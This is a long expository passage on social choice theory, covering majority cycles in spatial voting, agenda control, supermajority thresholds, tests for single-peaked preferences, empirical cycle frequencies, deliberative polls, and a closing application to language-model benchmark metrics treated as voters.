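Voters who rank sites by distance along a street never produce a majority cycle. But many decisions involve more than one quantity, and political scientists usually model these by treating each policy as a point in a plane or a higher-dimensional space. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Majority cycles can occur in this model, even though voters still rank options by distance.

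Suppose a council of three sets the budgets for roads and schools. A policy is a pair of numbers giving the changes in road and school spending since last year, in millions. The councillors' ideal points lie on a circle of radius 1 around "no change", at 90, 210 and 330 degrees. Councillor 1 wants (0, 1), councillor 2 wants (−0.87, −0.5) and councillor 3 wants (0.87, −0.5). Three proposals lie on the same circle, A at 110 degrees, B at 230 and C at 350. The table gives the angle between each councillor and each proposal. On a circle, a smaller angle means a shorter distance.

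| Councillor | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 140° | 100° | A, C, B |
| 2 | 100° | 20° | 140° | B, A, C |
| 3 | 140° | 100° | 20° | C, B, A |

A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, each by two votes to one.

Voters in the plane can rank three proposals in any order unless the proposals lie on one straight line. For each pair of proposals, the line halfway between them separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The three halfway lines meet at a single point and divide the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking. With more proposals, the plane excludes some rankings, but extra dimensions make them possible again. Elkind and colleagues show that every profile over *m* alternatives fits a space of *m* − 1 dimensions, so with enough issues the assumption doesn't exclude any profile.

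### Single-peaked on a circle

The councillors' rankings also fit a restriction that closely resembles Black's. Preferences are single-peaked on a circle if all voters share a circular order of the alternatives, and each voter can cut the circle somewhere to get a line on which their ranking is single-peaked. Different voters may cut it in different places. Elkind and colleagues give as examples choosing a weekday for a recurring meeting or a time for a daily event. The pattern also arises on an ordinary line if some residents want a facility as close as possible and others want it as far away as possible.

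Every ranking of three alternatives fits the circle, but only 224 of the 5,040 rankings of the seven days of the week do. Even so, Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner proved that voters with such preferences can produce every possible pattern of majority results.

To see why, suppose we want Tuesday to beat Friday without affecting any other pair. We add two voters with these rankings:

- Wednesday, Thursday, Tuesday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, Monday
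- Monday, Sunday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday, Thursday, Wednesday

Both rankings are single-peaked on the circle, because each voter's top two days, top three days and so on are consecutive days of the week. The two voters agree only on how to rank Tuesday and Friday, so their votes cancel out on every other pair of days. We can find two such voters for any pair of days, and by adding two for each pair we can produce any set of majority results, including any cycle.

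The median rule has no counterpart on a circle either. Elkind and colleagues report that if every alternative can win, only dictatorships are strategy-proof, even if each voter ranks the alternatives in order clockwise or anticlockwise from a favourite.

### Plott's symmetry condition

Some councils that set two budgets have a stable policy. Suppose five councillors have ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Any move away from (0, 0) puts the policy farther from the councillor there and from at least one member of each opposite pair, so at least three of the five oppose it.

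Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a stable policy generally requires this kind of balance. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, list his assumptions: a finite number of voters, differentiable utility functions, and at most one voter whose ideal point is the policy in question. Under these assumptions, no small change to the policy can win a majority exactly when the other voters can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move the policy in exactly opposite directions. They extend the result to a continuous population, where any wedge of directions from a stable policy must contain the same share of voters as the opposite wedge.

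A small change can upset the balance. If the councillor at (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.1), that councillor and those at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) all prefer a policy very slightly to the left of (0, 0.05) to the policy at (0, 0). These three form a majority.

The assumption about how many voters have their ideal point at the stable policy also matters. In an example from McKelvey and colleagues, two of five voters share an ideal point, and the other three voters' ideal points surround it without forming opposite pairs. The shared point is still stable because a change would need the support of all three other voters, and no change benefits all three.

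Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, proves that when preferences are smooth, almost no profile has a stable policy in two or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, or in three or more if it is even. An even number of voters can more easily have a stable policy in two dimensions because their ideal points can be balanced without being exactly symmetric. For example, if four voters' ideal points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross, the crossing point satisfies Plott's condition, and the diagonals still cross if the ideal points move slightly.

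### Majority votes that lead anywhere

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if the council has no stable policy and its voters rank policies by distance, the majority cycle extends across the whole policy space. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) generalizes this to voters with continuous utility functions, provided no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Except under extremely restrictive conditions, a chain of majority votes then leads from almost any policy to almost any other. Schofield also finds cycles throughout the policy space for almost all smooth profiles, but this result requires one more dimension than instability does, which means three dimensions for an odd number of voters and four for an even number.

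The table below shows such a chain for the three-member council. Each vote is between a new policy and the one before it. The last three columns give each councillor's distance from the policy in that row.

| Policy (roads, schools) | Adopted by | Councillor 1 | Councillor 2 | Councillor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | starting point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, −0.9) | 2 and 3 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
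| (−1.6, 0) | 1 and 2 | 1.89 | 0.89 | 2.52 |
| (1.6, 1.8) | 1 and 3 | 1.79 | 3.37 | 2.41 |

After three votes, the council has a policy that all three councillors consider worse than the one they started with. To construct this sequence of votes, we pick two councillors and draw the line through their ideal points. Reflecting the current policy across that line keeps its distance from both ideal points the same, so both councillors slightly prefer a point just short of the reflection to the current policy. By repeating this with different pairs, we can move the policy as far out as we like.

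The theorem establishes that these chains exist, but it doesn't predict whether a real council will follow one or where voting will stop. In this example, if anyone may propose a return to (0, 0), the council will accept it unanimously. An extreme outcome therefore requires someone to control the proposals and end the voting at the right moment.

### What limits the agenda

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that McKelvey's agenda setter has to know everybody's preferences, and that voters have to support proposals they barely prefer. Councillor 1, for example, supports the second change in the table for an improvement of about 0.01. Voters must also ignore what will happen next, and there must be no limit on how many proposals they consider or how far apart these are.

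Feld and colleagues also show that votes move policy towards the centre much more easily than away from it. They use a measure called the yolk, which is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If a stable policy exists, all median lines pass through it and the yolk is just that point. For the three councillors, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideal points, and its radius is 0.5.

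A single vote can increase the policy's distance from the yolk's centre by at most the yolk's diameter. A winning proposal is no further from the centre than the old policy's reflection in some median line, and because that line touches the yolk, the reflection is at most one diameter further from the centre than the old policy. In the council's chain, the distance grew from 0 to 0.9, 1.6 and 2.4, always by less than 1. With a yolk of radius 0.05, reaching a distance of 2.4 would take at least 24 votes.

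Procedure can limit the outcome more directly. British and American parliamentary rules normally include the existing policy in the last vote, so the outcome must be either that policy or something a majority prefers to it. Under such rules, the council could move at most a distance of 1 from (0, 0), however long the agenda.

Foresight among voters also helps, but how much depends on what the agenda setter may do. Suppose the original three-member budget committee can also choose a wasteful budget, which every member ranks directly below high. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) analyse an example with these preferences in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*. Suppose also that the high budget is in force and that a non-voting chair ranks the options, from best to worst, as wasteful, low, middle, high.

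| What members consider | What the chair may do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| only the current vote | announce proposals in advance | wasteful |
| later votes as well | announce proposals in advance | low |
| later votes as well | choose each of three proposals after seeing the previous vote | wasteful |

In the second case, the chair's best option is to announce the low budget first and the middle one second. The members know that if they reject low, middle will beat high. They prefer low to middle, so they accept low. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved more generally in 1984 that, with a fixed agenda and voters who think ahead, the chair cannot obtain a policy that the existing one covers. Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B. Here, the high budget covers the wasteful one, so the chair cannot obtain the wasteful budget.

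In the third case, the chair first proposes the middle budget. The members foresee that if they accept, the chair will propose low and then wasteful, and both will pass. If they refuse, the chair will only have time to move the budget from high to middle and then to low. A majority prefers wasteful to low, so the middle budget passes. All three members would rather have kept the high budget, but they can't secure it in any of the votes.

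Ali and colleagues prove that with enough rounds this always works if, for every policy other than the chair's favourite, some alternative is better for both the chair and a majority. When voters rank policies by distance, this condition almost always holds in three or more dimensions but typically fails in one or two. A chair facing a narrow question can therefore gain power by attaching other issues to it. The result also depends on a deadline, because earlier work found that the chair has much less power if the group can reconsider indefinitely. Institutions can prevent the wandering that McKelvey described, but some do so by letting whoever makes the proposals decide the outcome.

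### Voting on one issue at a time

*Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) responds to McKelvey by considering votes on one dimension at a time. If the three councillors vote on roads alone, their ideal changes are −0.87, 0 and 0.87, and the median is 0. On schools they are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the median is −0.5. The council adopts (0, −0.5), and no proposal to change only one budget can then win.

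This works because the councillors' preferences are separable, meaning that what they want on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of the other. Each issue then has its own line, on which everyone's preferences are single-peaked. When a councillor wants a larger school only if the town also builds a road to it, the school vote depends on whether this councillor expects the road to be built, and changing the order of the votes may change the policy.

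Even with separable preferences, the procedure only hides the cycle. Councillors 1 and 2 both prefer (−0.4, 0) to (0, −0.5), so a majority would accept cuts to roads in exchange for restoring the school budget, but the rules don't allow anyone to propose that package.

The result also depends on how the council defines the issues. If it votes on total spending and then on the difference between roads and schools, the medians are 0.37 and −0.37, which give a policy of (0, 0.37). The same councillors now raise the school budget instead of cutting it, and the sum of their distances from the policy falls from 3.23 to 3.08. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on Multiple Issues*, show that redefining the issues can systematically improve outcomes. If voters' ideal points have the same distribution on each issue, voting on the sum and then on the differences is often better than voting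 on the original issues.

Voting separately can also miss an option that everybody prefers. Suppose three voters decide on three projects. Each voter gains 1 from two of the projects but loses 3 from the third, and the project that hurts them is different for each voter. Every project passes by two votes to one. Each voter ends up with a net loss of 1, so all three would be better off rejecting all the projects.

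### Economic goods and saturating domains

These failures concern majority rule. Some other method might still meet Arrow's conditions when voters have the preferences that economists usually assume. Suppose a town provides two public goods, cycle paths and parks. Everyone prefers more of either good and has convex preferences, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. These assumptions rule out many rankings. For instance, nobody can rank 1 kilometre of path and 1 hectare of park above 2 kilometres and 2 hectares.

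But the residents can have a majority cycle over the bundles (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), where the first number is kilometres of path and the second is hectares of park, because the assumptions permit every possible ranking of the three. Residents who care mostly about parks rank the bundles in the order listed, and those who care mostly about paths reverse it. Someone who wants the two goods in balance puts (2, 2) first, while someone who is happy to trade a kilometre for a hectare puts it last, because it contains only four units in total and the others contain five. If the middle bundle were (3, 3), nobody could rank it last, because it contains more of both goods than (2.5, 2.5), the average of the other two. The restriction therefore prevents cycles among some bundles but not others.

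In 1979, Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved that such preferences still force a dictatorship under Arrow's other conditions. Le Breton and Weymark (2002) survey this result and the work that followed in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*. The result relies on free triples, which here means sets of three alternatives that voters can rank in every possible way, including ties. A pair of alternatives is trivial if some voter can rank it in only one way.

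A domain is saturating if it has at least two non-trivial pairs and a chain of free triples connects every such pair to every other, with each triple sharing two alternatives with the next. If all voters have the same saturating domain, every method that satisfies independence and weak Pareto and always returns a consistent ranking is a dictatorship.

The proof spreads a dictator's power along the chain:

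1. By independence, the group's ranking of a free triple depends only on how voters rank those three alternatives. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to each free triple separately and gives each one a dictator.
2. (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) form one free triple, and (2, 2), (4, 1) and (8, 0.5) form another. If they had different dictators, these two people could disagree about (2, 2) and (4, 1), and the group would have to follow both. So the two triples have the same dictator.
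3. Repeating this along the chains gives one dictator for all non-trivial pairs.
4. On a trivial pair, all voters have the same ranking because they share a domain. The group therefore agrees with the dictator there too.

Arrow's theorem can fail when triples are not linked. Suppose everyone ranks three urgent repairs above three luxuries, but may rank the items within each group in any order. One person can then decide the order of the repairs and another the order of the luxuries. Neither is a full dictator, and the method still satisfies Arrow's other conditions. The method escapes the theorem but is not very attractive. Barberà and colleagues observe that methods that avoid full dictatorship through small changes to an economic domain generally still have partial dictators like these.

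Le Breton and Weymark describe many other saturating domains. These include distance-based preferences in two or more dimensions and expected-utility preferences over lotteries with three or more prizes. The first case covers the council with two budgets, so any rule that avoids cycles there must give up another of Arrow's conditions. If people trade goods off at constant rates, the domain is saturating with three or more goods, but with two goods the group can adopt the preferences of the person with the median rate. Dictatorship results also hold for private goods when each person cares only about their own share.

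Knowing voters' preferences in more detail may not help. Suppose all voters give the same answers to a finite questionnaire, strictly preferring one of two bundles in each question. If they may have any continuous, monotonic preferences consistent with those answers, a theorem by James Redekop implies that dictatorships are still the only methods that satisfy Arrow's other conditions. A restriction that avoids dictatorship has to exclude far more preferences than any such questionnaire could.

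These results concern methods that rank all the alternatives. For methods that only have to choose from the available options, Le Breton and Weymark report that versions of Arrow's conditions are inconsistent on many economic domains but can be satisfied together on several others.

### Requiring more than a simple majority

A group can also keep pairwise voting but require a larger majority for one alternative to defeat another. With *m* alternatives, no cycle can occur if each defeat requires the support of more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the voters. In a cycle of all *m* alternatives, fewer than 1/*m* of the voters would oppose each of the *m* steps. Together, these opponents would make up less than the whole electorate, so at least one voter would support every step and thus have cyclic preferences. The same argument rules out shorter cycles.

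With three alternatives, the threshold is two thirds. Exactly two of the three councillors support each step in the council's cycle, so a rule that requires two thirds doesn't prevent the cycle. A rule that requires more than two thirds does, but with three voters that means unanimity. The threshold also rises quickly with the number of alternatives. With ten, ruling out every cycle requires a majority of more than 90%.

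When alternatives are points in a space, the majority needed to guarantee an unbeaten policy can depend on the number of dimensions instead of the number of alternatives. Joseph Greenberg showed in 1979 that in *d* dimensions an unbeaten policy always exists if a change requires more than *d*/(*d* + 1) of the votes. His result assumes that voters have continuous, convex preferences, and that the available policies form a bounded region that includes its edges and has no gaps or dents. In a plane, the threshold is again two thirds. If voters rank policies by distance, this is because some point in the plane always has at least a third of the voters on each side of every straight line through it, counting those on the line. At least a third of the voters therefore oppose any move away from that point. For the three councillors, (0, 0) is such a point. They can leave it if two votes are enough,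 as they did in the chain of votes, but not if all three must agree.

Both thresholds protect against the worst possible profile, and a less polarized electorate needs less protection. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, show that a 64% majority is enough to eliminate all cycles, whatever the number of dimensions, under two assumptions:

- For any two policies, a flat boundary separates the ideal points of those who prefer one from the ideal points of those who prefer the other. Distance-based preferences satisfy this.
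- The ideal points are spread over a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and their density is concave. This means that halfway between any two places in the region, the density of voters is at least the average of the densities at those places, and a corresponding condition holds at every other point between them.

*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) relaxes the second assumption. It is enough, for example, that the logarithm of the density is concave, as it is for a bell curve.

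Under these conditions, any flat cut through the average ideal point leaves at least 1/*e* of the voters, or about 36.8%, on each side. If the average voter prefers policy B to policy A, then at least 36.8% of voters do too, and A can get at most 63.2% against B. So if a proposal wins 64% against the existing policy, the average voter must prefer it. Each such change brings a policy the average voter likes better, so the group can never return to a policy it has left, and no proposal can win 64% against the average voter's ideal policy.

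The three councillors don't satisfy the second assumption, because they sit at three separate points with nobody in between. Any two of them have 66.7% of the votes, which is enough under a 64% rule, so their cycle remains. If a large electorate were instead spread evenly over the triangle between them, the most support any move away from the centre could get would be 5/9, or 55.6%.

The assumption is therefore about consensus, and it is least likely to hold where a society divides into separate camps. The number of issues that candidates treat as independent can also matter. Crès and Ünver (2005) start with a worst case in which a stable policy requires a very large majority, then suppose that candidates' platforms vary along only a few ideological dimensions, which are randomly linked to the issues. The majority needed for stability then falls towards 50% as the number of issues grows.

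Requiring a larger majority favours the existing policy. Under a 64% rule, a proposal that 60% of voters prefer fails, and a minority of just over 36% can block any change. Many policies may then be unbeaten, so the outcome depends on where the group started. If the three councillors require unanimity, every policy inside the triangle of their ideal points or at its corners is stable. If last year's budgets matched councillor 1's ideal, they would stay in force even though both of the others would prefer a move towards the centre. A group choosing among new options has no existing policy, so someone must first decide which option wins by default.

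## Testing real rankings for a restriction

A group doesn't need a larger majority or a fixed agenda if its members' rankings already fit a restriction that rules out cycles. Single-peakedness is easy to check when the line is known, as it is for budgets. A ballot fails the test if the voter ranks any alternative below both of its neighbours on the line. But when a committee ranks candidates for a job, it may not know whether any line fits. Leaving aside mirror images, there are 60 ways to line up five candidates and more than 10¹⁸ ways to line up 20, so trying every line soon becomes impractical.

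### Building the line from the outside in

A much faster method uses the fact that only an alternative at one end of the line can come last in a single-peaked ranking. Elkind and colleagues illustrate it with three voters:

- Voter 1: E, D, B, C, A
- Voter 2: E, D, C, B, A
- Voter 3: D, E, C, A, B

A and B each come last on some ballot, so they must be the two ends. Everybody ranks C last among the other three alternatives, so C goes next to one of the ends. That end must be A, because next to B, C would lie between E and B, and voter 1 prefers both to C. D and E can fill the remaining two places in either order, so the line is A, C, D, E, B or A, C, E, D, B.

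The order of D and E doesn't matter because every voter ranks both above everything else. In general, if all voters put the same group of alternatives on top, reversing that group's stretch of the line gives another line that fits the ballots. All the lines that fit the ballots differ only by such reversals.

The method stops if three of the remaining alternatives each come last on some ballot, or if the ballots rule out every position for an alternative. Suppose a fourth voter ranks the candidates D, E, A, C, B. The ends are still A and B, and C must still go next to one of them. But the fourth voter ranks C below both A and D, so C can't go next to A, where it would lie between them. Voter 1 has already ruled out the place next to B, so no line fits all four ballots.

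The test runs in time proportional to the number of voters times the number of alternatives, so it takes little longer than reading the ballots.

Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved in 2011 that a set of rankings is single-peaked on some line unless it contains one of two patterns:

- There are three alternatives, each of which some voter ranks last among the three.
- There are four alternatives W, X, Y and Z such that one voter prefers both W and X to Y, and Y to Z, while another prefers both Z and X to Y, and Y to W.

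Voters 1 and 4 form the second pattern, with B, D, C and A as W, X, Y and Z. When no line exists, at most three ballots and four alternatives are therefore enough to prove it. Only the first pattern can lead to a majority cycle, because rankings without it satisfy Arrow's weaker condition, which allows a separate line for every three alternatives.

Tests for other restrictions vary in difficulty. A test for value restriction checks every set of three alternatives. A test for single-crossing preferences takes one pair of alternatives at a time and separates the voters who disagree about it, until the voters form a line or a contradiction appears. Testing whether rankings could come from distances in a plane is much harder, and no known method is fast in every case.

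### Measuring a near-fit

Real rankings almost never pass the test for single-peakedness. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile of complete rankings without ties. Markström and colleagues expect some voters to deviate from single-peakedness even in countries where most people think in terms of left and right. One such voter can be enough to make a profile fail the test, so researchers also measure how much the rankings would have to change to become single-peaked.

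| Change to the rankings | Finding the smallest change that works |
|---|---|
| Remove voters | NP-complete |
| Remove alternatives | fast |
| Swap neighbouring alternatives on ballots | NP-complete |
| Merge alternatives that are next to each other on every ballot | fast |

"Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of voters and alternatives. For NP-complete problems, no known method is fast in every case.

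Finding the fewest voters to remove is hard because conflicts between voters can overlap. The proof by Robert Bredereck and colleagues starts from a network and turns each point into a voter. Each link gets three alternatives of its own. The two linked voters rank these so that, when everyone's ballots are combined, each of the three comes last among them for someone. In general, resolving this conflict with few removals requires removing one of the two linked voters. Finding the fewest voters to remove thus amounts to finding the fewest points that touch every link, a well-known NP-complete problem. The reverse holds for single-crossing preferences, where the problem can be solved quickly for voters but is NP-complete for alternatives.

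One can also divide the voters into groups, each with its own line. A fast test shows whether two groups are enough, but the problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of groups above two.

In practice, these results matter mainly when there are many alternatives and the line is unknown. If the line is known, one can find the voters to remove by checking each ballot separately. With few alternatives, one can repeat this check for every possible line, since there are only three lines for three alternatives and 12 for four.

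### How often majorities cycle

If voters choose their rankings independently and every ranking is equally likely, the chance of a cycle among three alternatives is 5.6% with three voters and 8.7% with 101, and it approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows. Adding alternatives has a much larger effect. In simulations with 25 voters, no alternative beat all the others 8.4% of the time with three alternatives, 16.6% with four, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten.

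Cycles are usually rarer than this in real data, especially in large electorates.

| Data | Voters in each contest | Contests with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 265 elections from 37 studies | few to many | 9.4% |
| 883 three-candidate contests, extracted from 84 elections run by the Electoral Reform Society | 350 to 1,957 | 0.7% |
| Three-candidate contests constructed from American National Election Studies surveys, 1970–2004 | 759 to 2,521 | 0.4% |
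| 189 ranked-ballot elections in the United States, 2004–2022 | not listed | 1 contest |

The first figure may be too high, because researchers are more likely to report an election if it contains a cycle. The 883 contests are not independent, since many share candidates and voters.

Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, looked at 10,354 nonpolitical polls and also found that cycles were rarer in polls with more votes. They occurred in 17% of polls with at least ten votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

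The only cycle among the 189 American elections was in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council. Researchers later found another in a 2022 school board race in Oakland, where one of the three majorities was 11,370 to 11,322.

When all rankings are equally likely, cycles are common because every pairwise vote is close to a tie and chance decides the winner. Real populations usually lean toward one option in each pair. If 52% of people prefer A to B, a random group of 11 will often have a majority for B, but a random group of 10,001 almost never will. Large electorates therefore tend to have the same majority preferences as the population, and these usually don't form a cycle. One model, which places voters and candidates in space, matched real ballots better than 11 alternatives did. In that model, the chance of a cycle was 5% with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000. But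 if the population's majority preferences do form a cycle, a large electorate will almost always reproduce it.

### Why a partial fit is often enough

In 1969 the political scientist Richard Niemi proposed measuring how close a group is to single-peakedness by the largest share of its members whose rankings fit one line. He found that cycles become less likely as this share rises. With three alternatives and no ties, the share is always at least two thirds. A line excludes only the voters who rank its middle alternative last, and putting the alternative with the fewest last-place rankings in the middle excludes at most a third of the group. The minimum share falls to one third with four alternatives and two fifteenths with five.

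Cycles are possible whenever the share of single-peaked voters is below 100%, but a high share allows them only in close contests. Suppose 95% of voters are single-peaked on the line low, middle, high, and the other 5% rank the middle budget last. Low beats middle only if more than 45% of all voters rank the budgets low, middle, high, since only they and the 5% prefer low to middle. If more than half hold that ranking, it is also the majority ranking, so there is no cycle. Low can therefore beat middle, middle beat high and high beat low only if between 45% and 50% hold that ranking and nearly everybody else prefers high to low. A cycle in the other direction requires the same conditions with low and high swapped.

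YouGov's Brexit poll, in which Remain narrowly beat the deal and the deal beat No Deal, came fairly close to meeting these conditions. If slightly more than 2% of voters had switched from preferring Remain over No Deal to the reverse, with their other preferences unchanged, the majority preferences would have formed a cycle.

Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman extended Niemi's work in 1986. Majority voting can avoid cycles even when many voters don't fit the line, because opposite rankings cancel out. Suppose 30 members of a committee of 101 rank the budgets high, low, middle, and another 30 rank them middle, low, high. These 60 members don't affect the result of any vote between two budgets. If the other 41 are single-peaked on the line low, middle, high, the whole committee has the same majority ranking as those 41. This holds even though the 30 members who rank middle last, almost a third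 of the committee, violate the condition.

Most large electorates probably include at least one voter with each possible ranking of three well-known candidates. Such an electorate violates both single-peakedness and Sen's value restriction, so whether a cycle occurs depends on how many people hold each ranking.

### Discussion and the common line

People might come closer to single-peakedness by talking to one another. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers interview a random sample of the public about an issue, send them balanced briefing material and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question experts and policy makers, and then answer the original interview questions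 again.

The nine polls covered 13 issues on which participants ranked three to five alternatives. List and colleagues used Niemi's measure and looked for the best line separately for the rankings from before and after the discussion. The table shows five of the issues.

| Issue | Participants | Alternatives | Share on the best line before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 132 | 4 | 52% | 80% |
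| Ways to meet electricity needs, Texas (HL&P) | 192 | 4 | 52% | 68% |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (SWEPCO) | 232 | 5 | 24% | 36% |
| Head of state, Australia | 343 | 3 | 83% | 78% |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 258 | 3 | 65% | 65% |

Across all 13 issues, the share rose by an average of ten percentage points. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, and hardly changed on the three prominent ones, which people had presumably already discussed.

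Agreement about first choices increased on only four issues and fell slightly on average, so participants did not simply converge on the same favourite. An experiment in New Haven also indicates that the discussion itself mattered. Half the participants discussed the local airport first and tax revenue second, and the other half did the reverse. In both groups, most or all of the increase on the tax revenue issue came during the part of the weekend when they discussed it.

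List and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Participants may reach "meta-agreement", agreeing on what the choice is about but not on what to choose. In a debate about energy, they might decide that the main issue is cost against the environment, learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas is in between, and then rank the three accordingly. Or they may just adopt the rankings of politicians they trust. Learning seems to have played a part. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge, the share on the best line rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end, and by five among the rest.

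It is harder to tell whether discussion creates a common line or only reveals one. In New Haven, the options for sharing tax revenue ran from full local control to a state requirement. This order was the best line before and after discussion, so discussion seems to have helped people recognise an order that was already there. The goals for electricity supply, such as low cost, new jobs and few outages, have no obvious order. In all three polls on these goals, the best line changed and the share of participants who fitted it rose, by nine to 14 points. List and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion can also construct a line. But in the two polls with five goals, only about a third of participants fitted the best line even after discussion, which means that few people can have shared it.

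A high share on one line doesn't prove that people have a common line in mind either. With three alternatives, the measure depends only on how often people rank each one last. If hardly anyone ranks a compromise last, the share will be high even if everybody has a different reason for accepting it.

The Australian poll shows that the Condorcet winner can change when the best line changes. Before the discussion, a president elected by the people was both the middle option on the best line and the Condorcet winner. Afterwards, a president appointed by parliament was both. Neither the line nor the winner changed among 227 people who were interviewed in the first round but did not take part in the discussion. The overall share of participants on the best line fell because less knowledgeable participants moved further from any common line. Their share fell from 86% to 68%, while the share among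 more knowledgeable participants rose from 79% to 88%.

All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner before and after the discussion, so the study has no case in which discussion resolved a cycle that had left a group without a winner. Nine of the issues come from polls about electricity in Texas. The statistical tests are approximate, because the researchers chose each line to fit the same data they used to measure the share.

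Meta-agreement may also have a drawback. Someone who opposes wind turbines because they spoil the landscape has a legitimate concern that doesn't fit on a line from cheap to clean. If the group settles on that line, this person has to drop the concern or remain an exception.

Discussion could even make cycles more likely. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members revise their rankings in response to one another. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them, whether or not the members reached meta-agreement.

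### Evaluation metrics as voters

The same tests apply when the "voters" are measurements. Developers compare language models on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), often using several metrics, such as accuracy and speed. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treat each metric as a voter that ranks the models. They use the HELM evaluation framework's results on MMLU, a benchmark with questions on 57 subjects.

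On formal logic, three of the models had these scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

If shorter times and answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The rankings on the three metrics therefore form a majority cycle, as the rankings of the three budget committee members do.

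Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic, because each subject had about 30,000 opportunities for a cycle. They searched 20 combinations of three metrics, and the 22 models form 1,540 groups of three.

A second analysis measured how often the rankings fit a restriction. It paired each of 83 sets of three to nine models with each of 42 sets of three to six metrics, giving 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of these (41%), the metrics' rankings were single-peaked in every subject, though the line could differ between subjects. The next table counts each subject in each setting separately and compares the results with random rankings.

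| | Actual rankings | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 69.1% | 34.7% |
| Consistent majority ranking | 93.7% | 66.6% |
| Single-peaked, three models and three metrics only | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Consistent majority ranking, three models and three metrics only | 98.3% | 94.4% |

The actual rankings clearly have more structure than random ones, but much of it comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Four of the six metrics in this analysis are versions of accuracy, which differ in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. The other two are time and length. Among settings with three metrics, the results depend heavily on the mix:

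| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, and either time or length | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One for accuracy, time and length | 39.8% | 80.8% |

When two of the three metrics measure accuracy, they usually agree and form a majority, so the third metric has little effect and the result is consistent. When the three metrics measure different things, their rankings are single-peaked less often than the 46.1% expected from random rankings of the same sets of models.

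The tie-breaking rule also affects the results. Gordienko and colleagues put models with equal scores in alphabetical order, which makes metrics agree on an order for tied models that the scores don't support. When they broke ties at random instead, the share of settings that were single-peaked in every subject fell from 41% to 30%.

As in elections, consistent majorities are more common than single-peaked rankings. Gordienko and colleagues also compared seven classification methods on 80 datasets from the OpenML collection by accuracy, training time and prediction time. The rankings weren't single-peaked on any dataset, but majorities produced a consistent ranking on 40.

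Counting the pairwise votes shows whether there is a cycle under the current weights on the metrics, but the result of a test for single-peakedness doesn't depend on those weights. If a benchmark's designer decides to count accuracy three times, single-peaked rankings remain single-peaked, and no cycle can appear as long as the total number of votes is odd. If the rankings aren't single-peaked, changing the weights can create a cycle.

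### Choosing metrics after the test

The test becomes misleading if designers use it to decide which metrics to keep. For example, the designer of the formal logic comparison could remove the cycle by replacing one of the three metrics with a near-copy of another that ranks the models identically.

| Metrics | Winner |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, a near-copy of accuracy, time | GPT-4 |
| Time, a near-copy of time, length | Qwen1.5 |
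| Length, a near-copy of length, accuracy | GPT-3.5 |

All three versions pass the test, because two different rankings of three models are always single-peaked on some line. A designer who favours one of the models can therefore make it win and cite the test as evidence that the leaderboard is sound.

Bias can arise even if the designer has no favourite. The rankings were single-peaked in every subject in 99% of the settings with only accuracy metrics, but in 33% of those that included time or length. Someone who tries several sets of metrics and keeps one that gives single-peaked rankings will tend to drop time and length. The leaderboard will then appear to show that different criteria give compatible rankings, when the designer has removed the criteria that didn't. Dropping models that stop the rankings from being single-peaked has a similar effect.

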